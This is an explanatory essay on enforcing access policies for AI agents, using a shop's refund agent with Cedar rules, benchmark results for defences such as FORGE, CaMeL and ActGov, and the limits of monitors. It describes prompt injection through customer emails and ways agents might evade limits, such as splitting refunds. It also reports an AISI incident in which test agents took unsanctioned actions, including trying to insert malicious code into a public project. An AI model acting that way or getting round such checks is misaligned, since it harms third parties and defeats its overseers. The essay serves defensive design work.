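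Refusals add more delay than checks because the agent has to call the model again to decide what to do next. In the drug-safety trials, the retries after refusals added an average of 7.9 seconds per trial. A check takes 0.72 milliseconds, so that is about as long as 11,000 checks.

The extra time can be worthwhile. On the airline tasks, run with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the average trial time rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds with FORGE, and the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Almost all of the gain in success came from tasks in which FORGE refused at least one call, where the rate rose by 31.1 percentage points. FORGE returns the reason for each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake. On similar retail tasks, the time hardly changed and the success rate rose by only about one percentage point.

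### When the policy engine fails

An enforcement point also needs a rule for when it receives no verdict. Millstone and colleagues' system refuses the call if it can't identify the agent, load the policies or evaluate them. At the shop, an outage under this rule would stop every refund that goes through an agent, including request 1, and staff would have to issue urgent refunds by hand.

The alternative is to let calls through until the engine recovers, but then all four refund requests would succeed. An attacker might even cause the outage. Surapani and colleagues describe one who induces so many calls requiring full evaluation that the engine can't keep up.

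The shop could reasonably make an exception for harmless calls, such as looking up stock levels. Reusing the policy engine's last decision on a refund would be riskier, because the agent may have read a customer's email since then. AWS's guidance on tool authorisation doesn't specify what the gateway does if the engine is unavailable, so the shop should find out before letting an agent issue refunds through the gateway.

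## Rules for which the needed facts are missing

An outage makes facts unavailable to the policy engine only temporarily, but some rules depend on a fact that no component the shop trusts ever has. The shop then has to enforce a similar rule that it can check, and some verdicts will be wrong where the two rules differ.

### Purpose

Suppose the shop wants its refunds agent to open a customer's past orders only if that serves the customer's request. The call `get_orders(customer=5512)` doesn't include a reason. The workflow record shows that the agent is working on case 881, but not why it is requesting the orders. It might be checking for a duplicate refund, acting on a misreading of the task, or following instructions in an email. The agent can state a reason, but it could also do so if an email had misled it.

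Tokens don't supply the missing facts. Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth permission such as `files.read` doesn't record which task the files are for or when that task ends. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent with a $1,500 spending limit for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and the agent finds one for $847. A spending-limit check would approve that fare, but it would also approve one of $1,400, because the payment service never receives the "cheapest" requirement in a form it can test.

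A rule that can't check an action's purpose usually checks for an event that normally goes with that purpose. In a sample rule from AWS, an agent can transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up within the past hour. This stops a payment to an account number the agent has only just read in an email. However, an agent under an attacker's influence might look up the attacker's account first, and the rule also blocks a legitimate transfer if the lookup was more than an hour earlier.

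The purpose of an action can also depend on what the agent does next. Reading a customer's address serves the request if the agent then sends a replacement there, but not if it passes the address to someone else. The enforcement point has to allow or deny the read before the agent does either.

### Meaning in free text

A shop might forbid its agents to put confidential information in emails to customers. A rule can compare an email's recipient with a list, but it can't check the body that way, because the body is ordinary prose. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email that contains customer data from a different task, which makes the call wrong even though every argument has the right type.

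Many systems search the text for patterns, such as sixteen-digit card numbers. That search misses a sentence like "the previous customer's card was declined twice", and it may block a sixteen-digit parcel number. Millstone and colleagues claim only "best effort" for this part of their system, although none of their trials failed in the stage that included it.

Another substitute is a rule based on what the agent has read, rather than on the words in its email. The shop could block all outgoing email once an agent has opened a confidential note. This catches paraphrases, but it also stops the agent from telling a customer that a refund has gone through.

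Judges disagree about what a text reveals even when they have time to read it. Millstone and colleagues had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, use criteria written in advance to decide whether each agent's answer disclosed a protected fact, in whatever words. The models' agreement was 96.9% for findings of no disclosure, but only 73.3% for findings of disclosure. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real uncertainty about what counts as disclosure.

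### Totals and combinations

The shop's refund rule allows up to 150 at a time, so an agent that issues 20 refunds of 120 pays out 2,400 without breaking it. An ordinary Cedar rule doesn't have the total because Cedar evaluates one request at a time, but in this case software can easily add up the refunds.

AWS's Dogwood, a separate language that also accepts every Cedar rule, can count earlier events or add up their amounts. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules can look back over at most 24 hours of a single session, and the calling program supplies the session's identifier. With a refund limit of 500 per session, an agent could issue four refunds of 120 before the rule stopped it. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so if the shop's program opens a new session for every refund case, the agent could issue one such refund in each of 20 cases without reaching the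 limit.

A rule that limits a total can also fail when calls overlap. Suppose the agent has refunded 360 and proposes two more refunds of 120 at the same moment. If the engine checks each call before it has a record of the other, each seems to bring the total to 480, and the agent ends up refunding 600. InfoQ (2026), in an article about Dogwood, warns that a policy can work for calls made in sequence and fail for parallel ones. The article also notes that the engine has to store events, that checks may take longer as the log grows, and that Cedar's automated analysis tools don't work on rules that refer to history.

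The payment software is a safer place to keep the refund total. It can keep one total for each agent or customer and update it in the same operation as the payment, so starting a new session doesn't reset it. The total would still leave out money that the agent gives away by other means, such as vouchers.

Combinations of information are harder to limit than sums of money. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that can read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, and could infer a relationship that appears in none of them. A suitable rule would be "learn no more about this person than the task requires", but no component records what a model can infer. A list of forbidden combinations would have the same gaps as a blocklist, since 20 fields make 190 pairs and over a million larger combinations. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanism against seven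 requirements, and a limit on the combined use of information was the only requirement that no family met more than partially.

### General-purpose tools

A single permission to use a shell, a browser or the internet lets an agent do a vast number of different things. An organisation may want an agent to use the internet only to download software for its task, but permission to connect applies whatever the agent uses the connection for.

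An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how wide the difference can be. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times using seven models, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. AISI discovered the activity in July 2026, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

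No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had permitted internet access, and nobody had told the agents not to use it in this way. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the task's wording led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. Because of these unusual conditions, the figure of 10 runs in 122 doesn't measure how often agents in ordinary use would do such things. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

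A list of permitted websites is the usual substitute for a rule about effects. It blocks a legitimate download from a site that nobody listed. It can also allow too much, because many sites that offer software for download let visitors post messages and upload files.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if whoever writes it has identified every way the program can send a message, some of which may be hard to find. This is feasible for a tool that does one thing, but for a shell it is the same hopeless task as writing a complete blocklist.

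### A fifth refund request

Suppose a staff member opens case 881 and tells the refunds agent, "Read the customer's email and do what it asks." The email asks for a refund, and the agent calls `issue_refund(order=881, amount=120)`. The refund should go ahead because the staff member has refund rights, the amount is within the limit, and the staff member deliberately left the choice to the customer.

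| Request | What the staff member asked for | Who chose the refund | Right verdict | Provenance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refund | Staff member | Allow | Allow |
| 4 | A summary of the email | Customer | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | Whatever the email asks | Customer | Allow | **Refuse (wrong)** |

The provenance rule blocks request 5 because the customer's email led to the call, as in request 4. The missing fact is how much of the decision the staff member meant to hand over.

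The other defences also have trouble with this instruction. Palumbo and colleagues' policy checks whether the user asked for the kind of effect that a call would have, but "do what it asks" doesn't mention any effect. If the check treats the instruction as requesting nothing, it refuses the refund, but if it treats it as requesting everything, the agent could also send vouchers or change the delivery address. CaMeL has to write its plan before the email is read, so the plan includes a refund only if the planning model predicts that the customer will want one.

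Such tasks are common in real work, but older tests of agent security contain few of them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a notice on a checkout page that shoppers must log in first. An undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks. It completed 6.7% with Progent and 10.0% with PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models it used. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to change its plan as it works, so defences that stick to an initial plan look better there. Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so the results show how the defences perform without human help.

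Relaxing the defences for these tasks would be risky. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeed much more often when the user defers to whatever the content says than when the user specifies the action.

The shop can handle request 5 by having the staff member set the limits of the handover. When opening the case, the staff member could tick a box that lets the customer choose a refund and enter a maximum of 120. The case system would record this as a fact that the model can't change. The shop's forbid rule then needs an exception:

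```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has origin &&
  (context.origin == "staff" ||
    (context has handover &&
     context.handover.order == resource &&
     context.input.amount <= context.handover.max_amount))
};
```

The permit rule needs the same alternative. Requests 4 and 5 now get different verdicts, because only request 5 comes with a handover. But the shop is enforcing a narrower instruction than the staff member gave, so if the email asks for a replacement instead of a refund, the agent has to go back and ask the staff member.

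### Chains that cross organisations

A customer might ask the shop for the refund through a personal agent run by another company. The shop wants to pay only if the customer authorised the request. But the customer gave the instruction in the other company's system, and only that company can have a record of it and of what the agent read afterwards.

The shop could accept a signed statement from the other company. The signature would prove who made the statement, but it wouldn't show whether the company had checked the customer's wishes or whether its agent had followed an instruction in an advertisement. Accepting such statements from anyone would let a careless company's agents obtain wrongful refunds, while accepting none would turn away customers with genuine claims.

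Surapani and colleagues list questions that such partners still have to settle, including who may vouch for an agent, how quickly a withdrawn permission takes effect elsewhere, how one company's description of a task translates into another's permissions, and who is liable for harm. Even internally, many organisations can't always trace agents' actions to a responsible person. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% could do so in all their environments.

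Rules that depend on earlier actions can also fail within a single company. For example, AWS's temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in another AWS account or region.

The shop can work around the problem by asking the customer to confirm the refund while logged in to their own account. That gives the shop a fact it can check, but it removes some of the convenience that led the customer to use an agent.

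### What one run cannot show

Better records would supply some of these missing facts. But Schneider proved that a monitor cannot enforce certain rules even with a complete record of what a system does. His result covers monitors that follow a system step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can use only information from the current run.

Let Π be the set of all runs that a system could produce. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule has the form

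Π satisfies the rule exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ in Π

where *p* is a test that considers one run by itself. A violation must also show after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later may undo it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

"The agent never issues a refund after reading a customer's email" is a rule of this kind. "Customers' emails never influence refunds" is not. To see why, compare how two agents would respond to two possible emails:

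| | The email asks for a refund | The email only says thank you |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Issues the refund | Issues the refund |
| Agent B | Issues the refund | Does nothing |

Agent A issues the refund either way, but the email determines what agent B does. If the email asks for a refund, both agents read it and issue the refund, so a monitor has identical records of them and must give both the same verdict. Only agent B breaks the rule, but the evidence for that would come from a run with a different email, which never took place. This is similar to the argument about blocklists, except that the identical input is now a whole run instead of the text of a call.

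The same limit applies to secrets. An agent's reply can depend on a confidential note without repeating any of it. To guarantee that the note has no influence on the agent's replies, a monitor would have to determine what the agent would have written if the note had been different.

Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such influence enforce a stricter rule. For example, a ban on refunds after the agent reads an email also stops agent A, which did nothing wrong. Any monitor that has to rule out influence from a single run will therefore sometimes mark influence where there was none.

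The proof doesn't cover methods that use other evidence. AttriGuard replays a step with the untrusted text weakened to try to determine what would have happened in the other column of the table. CaMeL examines a plan before running it. Schneider left open how much more such methods could enforce. Basin and colleagues (2012) mention later models of monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt a system. These can do more than Schneider's monitors, but inserting or suppressing an action doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different email.

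Other rules fail because the monitor can never declare at any given moment that the agent has broken them. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a presentation on this research, gives the examples "every request is serviced" and an average running time of three seconds. If a customer has waited a week for an answer, the agent might still reply tomorrow. An average that misses its target can also recover later.

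A monitor can enforce a limit on total refunds because the refund that exceeds the limit appears in the run, but the monitor must store the running total. Schneider observes that storing a sum of past values can in theory take ever more memory, but expects that the rules used in real systems will need only modest amounts.

### Narrower tools and human approval

A developer can sometimes remove the need for a missing fact by making the tool narrower. Instead of `issue_refund(order, amount)`, the shop could offer its agent `refund_returned_items(order)`, which looks up which goods have arrived at the warehouse and calculates the amount itself. A customer's email can't make this tool pay for goods that never came back. For emails, the shop could offer a fixed message with spaces for the order number and the amount, so that the agent has nowhere to put confidential text. An agent that needs software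 could get a tool that fetches named packages from a collection the organisation has approved, and no other internet access.

Each of these tools does less than the one it replaces. The refund tool can't make a goodwill payment, and the fixed message can't answer an unusual question. A developer has to build and maintain every tool, and staff will push for the general tool whenever the narrow ones don't cover a case.

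Holding a call for a person to review works in more cases. A staff member may know that a customer is owed a favour, or recognise that a paragraph gives away a supplier's problems. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the exact action and its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the call. The approver should also be able to edit the arguments or narrow the permission, instead of only approving or refusing the call.

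Approving held calls by hand takes time. If the shop holds 200 refunds a day and each needs two minutes, someone spends nearly seven hours a day on them. Millstone and colleagues advise reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises, since busy approvers stop reading them. Approval also achieves little if the approver doesn't have the missing fact either, as when a refund depends on whether a vase arrived broken and nobody in the office can tell.

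### Letting a model supply a fact

A language model can read an email and estimate what it reveals, or read a request and infer its purpose. The policy engine could treat the model's output as another fact, though people disagree about whether it should.

The main objection to letting a model supply the missing facts is that it may be the same model the policy is meant to control. AWS argues that a secure system must treat the language model as an untrusted actor. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that if the software around the agent can't reliably supply attributes such as purpose, a rule either refuses too much or depends on values "produced by the very model it governs". They add that training rewards models for meeting a measurable goal, which may differ from what the user authorised. Using a separate model reduces this problem, but an attacker's text may mislead that model too.

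An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a model misses one attack in ten and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one attack through.

However, an imperfect fact is often the only one available. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 refund calls are wrongful. Suppose a model catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the proper calls. If the shop refuses every flagged call, it turns away about 20 customers with proper claims to stop nine wrongful payments. If it holds those calls for review instead, a staff member checks about 29 calls rather than 1,000, and the expected loss falls from 1,200 to 120. A model can therefore help choose which refunds a person should check even if it isn't reliable enough to decide them.

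*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model only fills in facts, and fixed rules decide on the action. Each fact has a fixed set of possible values. Ordinary software fills in what it can, such as whether the task permits a tool, and a model fills in facts that require reading, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of facts that would satisfy the rules but violate a stated safety requirement. The solver can rule out such gaps in the rules, but it can't check whether the model will label an argument's source correctly.

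They tested the system on AgentDyn, among other benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model, the results were as follows:

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ActGov, with rules developed for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |

ActGov let the agent complete far more of these tasks than Progent or CaMeL, while stopping nearly all the attacks. The last row shows how much this result depended on rules developed for similar work. The 60.0% may also be somewhat inflated, because Zhang, Peng and colleagues divided pairs of tasks and attacks between development and testing, so the same task could appear in both. The attacks came from the benchmark, so the results are weak evidence of how ActGov would perform against an attacker who writes text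 specifically to mislead the model that fills in the facts.

A model that supplies a fact also has to do so before the tool call runs. In one of Millstone and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed everything that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the user, and could replace unsafe messages. Protected data still reached the agent, or another failure occurred, in 58.6% of trials, compared with 61.9% without the reviewer. By the time the reviewer received a message, the tools had already returned the data and made any changes.

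The reliability of a model's answer also depends on who wrote the text it reads. For request 5, the shop could ask a model whether the staff member's message requests a refund, leaves the choice to the customer, or does neither. The model would read only that message, so the customer's email couldn't influence the answer. The model might still misunderstand the staff member, but if the case system recorded a maximum for every order, that would limit the cost of a mistake. If the shop instead asks a model whether the customer's account of a broken vase is true, the model has to rely on evidence the customer wrote. The shop can use that answer to send doubtful claims to a person, but a favourable answer shouldn't be enough to release the money.

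## Writing, testing and maintaining policies

A policy can be wrong even when the policy engine has every fact it needs. The shop's refund rule gives the right answer to four requests, but a larger business needs rules for many more agents and tools, and someone has to write them, test them and update them as the work changes.

### 36,000 combinations

Suppose the shop grows until it has 20 agents, 15 workflows and 40 tools. It sorts the origin of each call into three classes: staff, the shop's own records, and outsiders. The number of combinations is

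20 × 15 × 40 × 3 = 36,000

At a minute each, deciding them all would take 600 hours, and that leaves out amounts and the rights of individual staff members.

Default deny removes much of this work, because the shop only has to list what it wants to allow. Grouping removes more. If the shop sorts its agents into 5 roles, its workflows into 4 kinds, its tools into 6 classes and its origins into "inside" and "outside", only 5 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 240 combinations remain. Each simplification brings its own kind of mistake:

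| Simplification | Mistake it can cause |
|---|---|
| Default deny | The engine refuses a legitimate call that nobody thought to list |
| Agents grouped into roles | The vouchers agent can issue refunds, because it shares a "payments" role with the refunds agent |
| Workflows grouped into kinds | An agent can issue a refund while changing a delivery address, because both jobs are "customer cases" |
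| Tools grouped into classes | An agent that needs order dates can also look up bank details, because both tools "read records" |
| Origins grouped into two | A customer's comment in an order record counts as an instruction from staff |

Unneeded permissions multiply when one rule combines several groups. Suppose the refunds agent needs `issue_refund` in refund cases, and the vouchers agent needs `send_voucher` in complaints. A single rule covering both agents, both workflows and both tools allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but the shop needs only two. Two narrower rules would exclude the other six but make the policy longer.

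People often write broad permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every shell command, or every Python command, which is nearly as broad.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ActGov, argue that hand-written policies get harder to maintain as an organisation adds tools. ActGov's rules therefore refer to general properties, such as whether a tool sends data out, instead of particular files or recipients. If the shop did the same, its existing rules would cover a new email tool, but only once someone had marked it as sending data out.

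### From a sentence to a rule

Most company policies exist only as prose. The shop's handbook might contain the sentence "Staff may refund orders of up to 150 once the customer has returned them." Leaving out the workflow and the origin, one translation into Cedar is

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.user in Role::"refund-staff" &&
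  resource.total <= 150 &&
  resource.return_status == "received"
};
```

This rule limits the size of the order but not the size of the refund, so the agent could refund 500 for an order of 120. If the author tests `context.input.amount` instead of `resource.total`, the limit applies to the refund. A customer who returns an item worth 120 from an order of 400 can then get a refund that the original rule would refuse. The manager who wrote the sentence may not have considered this case.

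"Returned" could mean that the customer has posted the parcel, that the warehouse has received it, or that someone has inspected the goods. It is also unclear whether a customer who keeps half the order has returned it. The author probably pictured a person issuing the refund, so the sentence doesn't specify whether staff can leave that to an agent. Nor does "may" make clear whether the shop forbids all other refunds, such as those for lost parcels. These are business decisions, and a translator who doesn't notice them will make them by accident.

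*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that settles such questions before anyone writes the policy. In one example, a musician shares an album online. One sentence lets band members download any track, and the next reads "The producer may also download any track." The second sentence probably gives the producer a separate permission, but it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may download.

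A language model proposes a reading of each sentence, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves the readings in small pieces. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permissions is complete, the reviewer decides that too. From the approved pieces, AutoCedar calculates a floor *F*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling *C*, the most that it may allow. A model then writes the Cedar policy *P*, and a solver checks that

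*F* ⊆ Allowed(*P*) ⊆ *C*

If the check fails, the model is told to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with an example of a request the policy gets wrong. When the developers deleted the rule against downloading embargoed tracks, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads one.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) questions whether a language model can help here at all. It argues that if an administrator's description of a policy is complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can compile it, and if the description is ambiguous, nobody has a correct answer against which to check the model's reading. AutoCedar partly avoids this problem because the model can help a person find the ambiguities, which the person can then resolve, but the result still depends on the quality of the person's answers.

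### How often translated rules are wrong

Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks on translated rules. A coverage check looks for requirements that no rule represents, and a faithfulness check looks for rules that the text doesn't justify. Software can do part of this by numbering the requirements and making every rule cite one. To check meaning, a model can describe each rule in plain English for comparison with the original sentence. In Palumbo and colleagues' version, the model doesn't see the original sentence, which makes it less likely to read the intended meaning into a faulty rule.

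*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that translates sentences into NGAC, a NIST standard that stores a policy as a graph. The system translated 95.7% of 714 sentences correctly and made errors in the other 31. A check based on plain-English descriptions flagged about 75 sentences (10.5%) for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. A careful reviewer could therefore read about 75 sentences instead of 714 and leave only five errors.

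Checking only the form of the rules does much worse. In earlier work by the same group, five such tests caught 9.2% of the planted errors in meaning. For example, a well-formed rule can open a patient's whole record when the sentence allows access only to the medical identifier. Meaning can also be lost after a correct translation. NIST's NGAC software can't express conditions such as "after registration closes", so Habib and colleagues' system exports them as comments, which don't affect the verdict.

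The AutoCedar study tested ways of writing Cedar policies on 200 cases with a known correct policy. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policy directly, 132 policies (66.0%) allowed exactly the right requests. With AutoCedar and the same model, 178 (89.0%) did. Of the other 22 runs, three didn't finish and 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of those 19, the floor required the policy to allow requests it should have refused. The study didn't test the system with human reviewers, who might have caught some of these errors. But a model had written the requirements from exact specifications, so they were clearer than most company handbooks.

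The gap between the methods was wider on requirements from real software projects. Of 316 test requests, AutoCedar's vocabulary of users, actions and resources could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly. It did worst on a healthcare system, where its categories were so broad that its rules lost distinctions the requirements depended on, the same mistake as putting order dates and bank details in one class of tool.

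A convincing explanation of a policy is weak evidence that the policy is right. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had models explain 587 cloud access policies and then rebuild each one from the explanation. The best model, Grok 3, rebuilt 93.7% exactly, but models without a reasoning mode rebuilt only 15.4% to 45.8%. One Claude model's explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar, although the policies often differed. Newer models would probably do better, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation could still miss differences between the policies.

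### Rules for an airline and a shop

The best evidence that formal rules can help agents do ordinary work comes from Palumbo and colleagues' tests of FORGE on simulated customer service. They translated the written policies of an airline and an online retailer into several dozen formal rules each. Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each. Every agent's prompt included the written policy, and half the agents also had FORGE to enforce the formal rules. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

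| | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

GPT-5.2 improved most, and Gemini did slightly worse on both sets of tasks. Almost all of the improvement on airline tasks came from those in which FORGE refused at least one call.

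These scores miss some of the effect on compliance, because the benchmark doesn't check every rule. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. Both written policies allow only one tool call at a time, but no formal rule covered this, a gap that a coverage check should find. In the airline tests, agents broke this requirement in about a third of the turns in which they called tools, with or without FORGE.

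### Refusals that give a reason

An error message alone doesn't show whether the tool is broken or the call is forbidden, so the agent may repeat the call or give up. FORGE's refusals include the reason. In the airline tests, FORGE refused 22 calls because the agent had added baggage that the customer hadn't requested, and an agent given this reason can book again without the bags. FORGE refused at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of them. In retail, agents succeeded in 108 of 131 such trials. Palumbo and colleagues didn't test refusals without reasons, so it isn't clear how much of this success is due to the explanations.

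Refusing an agent's action can come too late to help. For example, a phone company's agent may already have done the troubleshooting in the wrong order by the time it tries to change a customer's account. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore gives the agent the next required step before it acts. GPT 5.4 turned each company's written policy into a flow chart, and the researchers checked the charts by hand. During the conversation, a second copy of the model works out which step the agent has reached.

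The share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over airline, retail and telecom work. In telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, it rose from 19% to 61%. A system that checked only calls that change something, and explained its refusals, reached 20%. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent completed 67.5% in all four attempts when the second model worked from the flow chart, and 35.0% when it worked from the policy's original text. However, PolicyGuide doesn't enforce the policy, because an agent can get past its check by immediately repeating a blocked call, so a shop that used it would still need a policy engine.

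Giving a reason for a refusal can also help an agent get around the rule. If the shop's agent learns that a refund of 200 exceeds the limit of 150, it might issue two refunds of 100. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each refusal in auto mode comes with its reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

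### What automated analysis can prove

Tests cover only the requests that someone tries, whereas a solver can consider every possible request. Cedar's analysis tools turn policies into logical formulas and search for a request that satisfies them. The shop could use this to find:

- a dead rule, such as a permit that requires an amount both above 150 and below 100
- a conflict, such as a forbid rule that cancels a permit completely
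- a set of rules that together refuse every refund
- a request that the new version of the policy allows and the old version refuses.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes similar checks on rules that developers write in plain English. AgentCore converts the text to Cedar, compares it with the declared format of the tools, and warns about rules that seem too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A permit without conditions is clearly too permissive, but the solver cannot detect that a refund limit of 500 is too high when the shop wanted 150.

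The shop can state some of its intentions separately, for example that no agent may ever change the payout account. ActGov's solver checks the rules against these statements, but it can't detect that someone forgot to write a statement. A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, records of normal tasks and attacks that got through. The normal tasks show which rules are too strict, and the attacks show which are missing. An administrator reviews the rules before the system uses them.

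In the music example, an easy mistake is to express "band members may download" by giving each user a role and testing whether it is "band member". The rule is valid, but it lets members of any band download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check in AutoCedar can detect this, so a reviewer has to catch it when approving the vocabulary.

Analysing the policy alone also can't detect a mismatch between the policy and the software that supplies its facts. If the refund rule tests for "refund-case" and the case system writes "refund_case", the rule is logically sound but never applies. Palumbo and colleagues' translation process checks for such mistakes by comparing the rules' assumptions with records of real runs.

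Tools can still help people compare a policy with what they wanted. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built one that calculates which requests a cloud policy allows, or how two versions differ. A language model then shortens the result, and the tool discards the shortened version if it differs too much from the exact one. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

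### Replaying old calls

Before switching to a new policy, the shop can run last month's tool calls through it and compare the verdicts with what should have happened. The log has to include the agent, user, workflow and origin as well as the text of each call. Two rates matter:

wrongful refusal rate = proper calls refused ÷ all proper calls

wrongful allowance rate = improper calls allowed ÷ all improper calls

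Anthropic measured wrongful refusals and wrongful allowances for the classifier in auto mode, which is a language model rather than a set of formal rules. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly refused 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it wrongly allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. The classifier's faster first stage, used alone, would have cut wrongful allowances to 6.6% but raised wrongful refusals to 8.5%.

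The sample of 52 is small because harmful calls are rare in ordinary logs, which makes wrongful allowances hard to estimate. Suppose the shop's log contains ten improper refunds and the new policy refuses them all. A policy that wrongly allows a quarter of improper refunds would still refuse all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The shop should therefore add constructed cases, such as the refund requests with identical text, and run them again after every policy change.

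Proper calls can be missing from a log too. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's policy ten times and revised each version until it agreed with a second judgement by the same model on every recorded decision. They then tried the policies on three new tasks, and the success rate ranged from 53% to 100%. Most of the failures that they analysed came from one misread requirement about cancellations. Let *h* mean that the customer booked within the past 24 hours, *b* that the ticket is business class, *c* that the airline cancelled the flight, *i* that the customer has insurance, and *r* that the reason is one the insurance covers. The airline allows a cancellation if

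*h* ∨ *b* ∨ *c* ∨ (*i* ∧ *r*)

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The faulty translations in effect required

*r* ∧ (*h* ∨ *b* ∨ *c* ∨ *i*)

so a business-class passenger who simply changed plans could no longer cancel. The recorded runs contained three attempted cancellations, and the judging model considered all three improper. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the records perfectly. For each rule, the shop should therefore check that its test cases include both calls that should pass and calls that should not.

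A high rate of refusals in a replay can also mislead. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to translate an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from a benchmark that has no safety policy. Among the ordinary tasks attempted with basic web tools, the new policy would have blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the rules that agents broke most often required them to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change. The agents may have broken the policy each time, but a rule that blocked every change would have produced the same result. A replay also can't show whether, after a refusal, an agent would have asked for confirmation and finished the task.

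### When tools and requirements change

A tested policy can stop working when a developer changes a tool. Suppose a developer renames `issue_refund` to `create_refund`. The old permit no longer applies, so the engine refuses every refund until somebody complains and the developer updates the permit. If nobody also updates the forbid rule that protects against untrusted origins, that rule no longer applies to refunds, and staff are unlikely to notice because legitimate refunds still go through. Adding an argument can cause similar trouble. If the tool gains a `currency` field, the limit of 150 may apply to a currency worth far more than the original one.

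Mondl and colleagues generate Cedar's schema from the tools' definitions, so a rule that refers to a missing tool or field causes an error when the policy loads. This would catch the renamed tool but not the new currency field, because the old rule would still be valid after the field was added.

Moving a policy to another product takes more work. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that a coding agent must scan its code after the latest edit and before uploading it. The rule depends on a list of the editing tools in Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Another program has different tools, so the rule needs a new list. If that list omits an editing tool, an agent could use that tool to change the code after the scan and still upload it.

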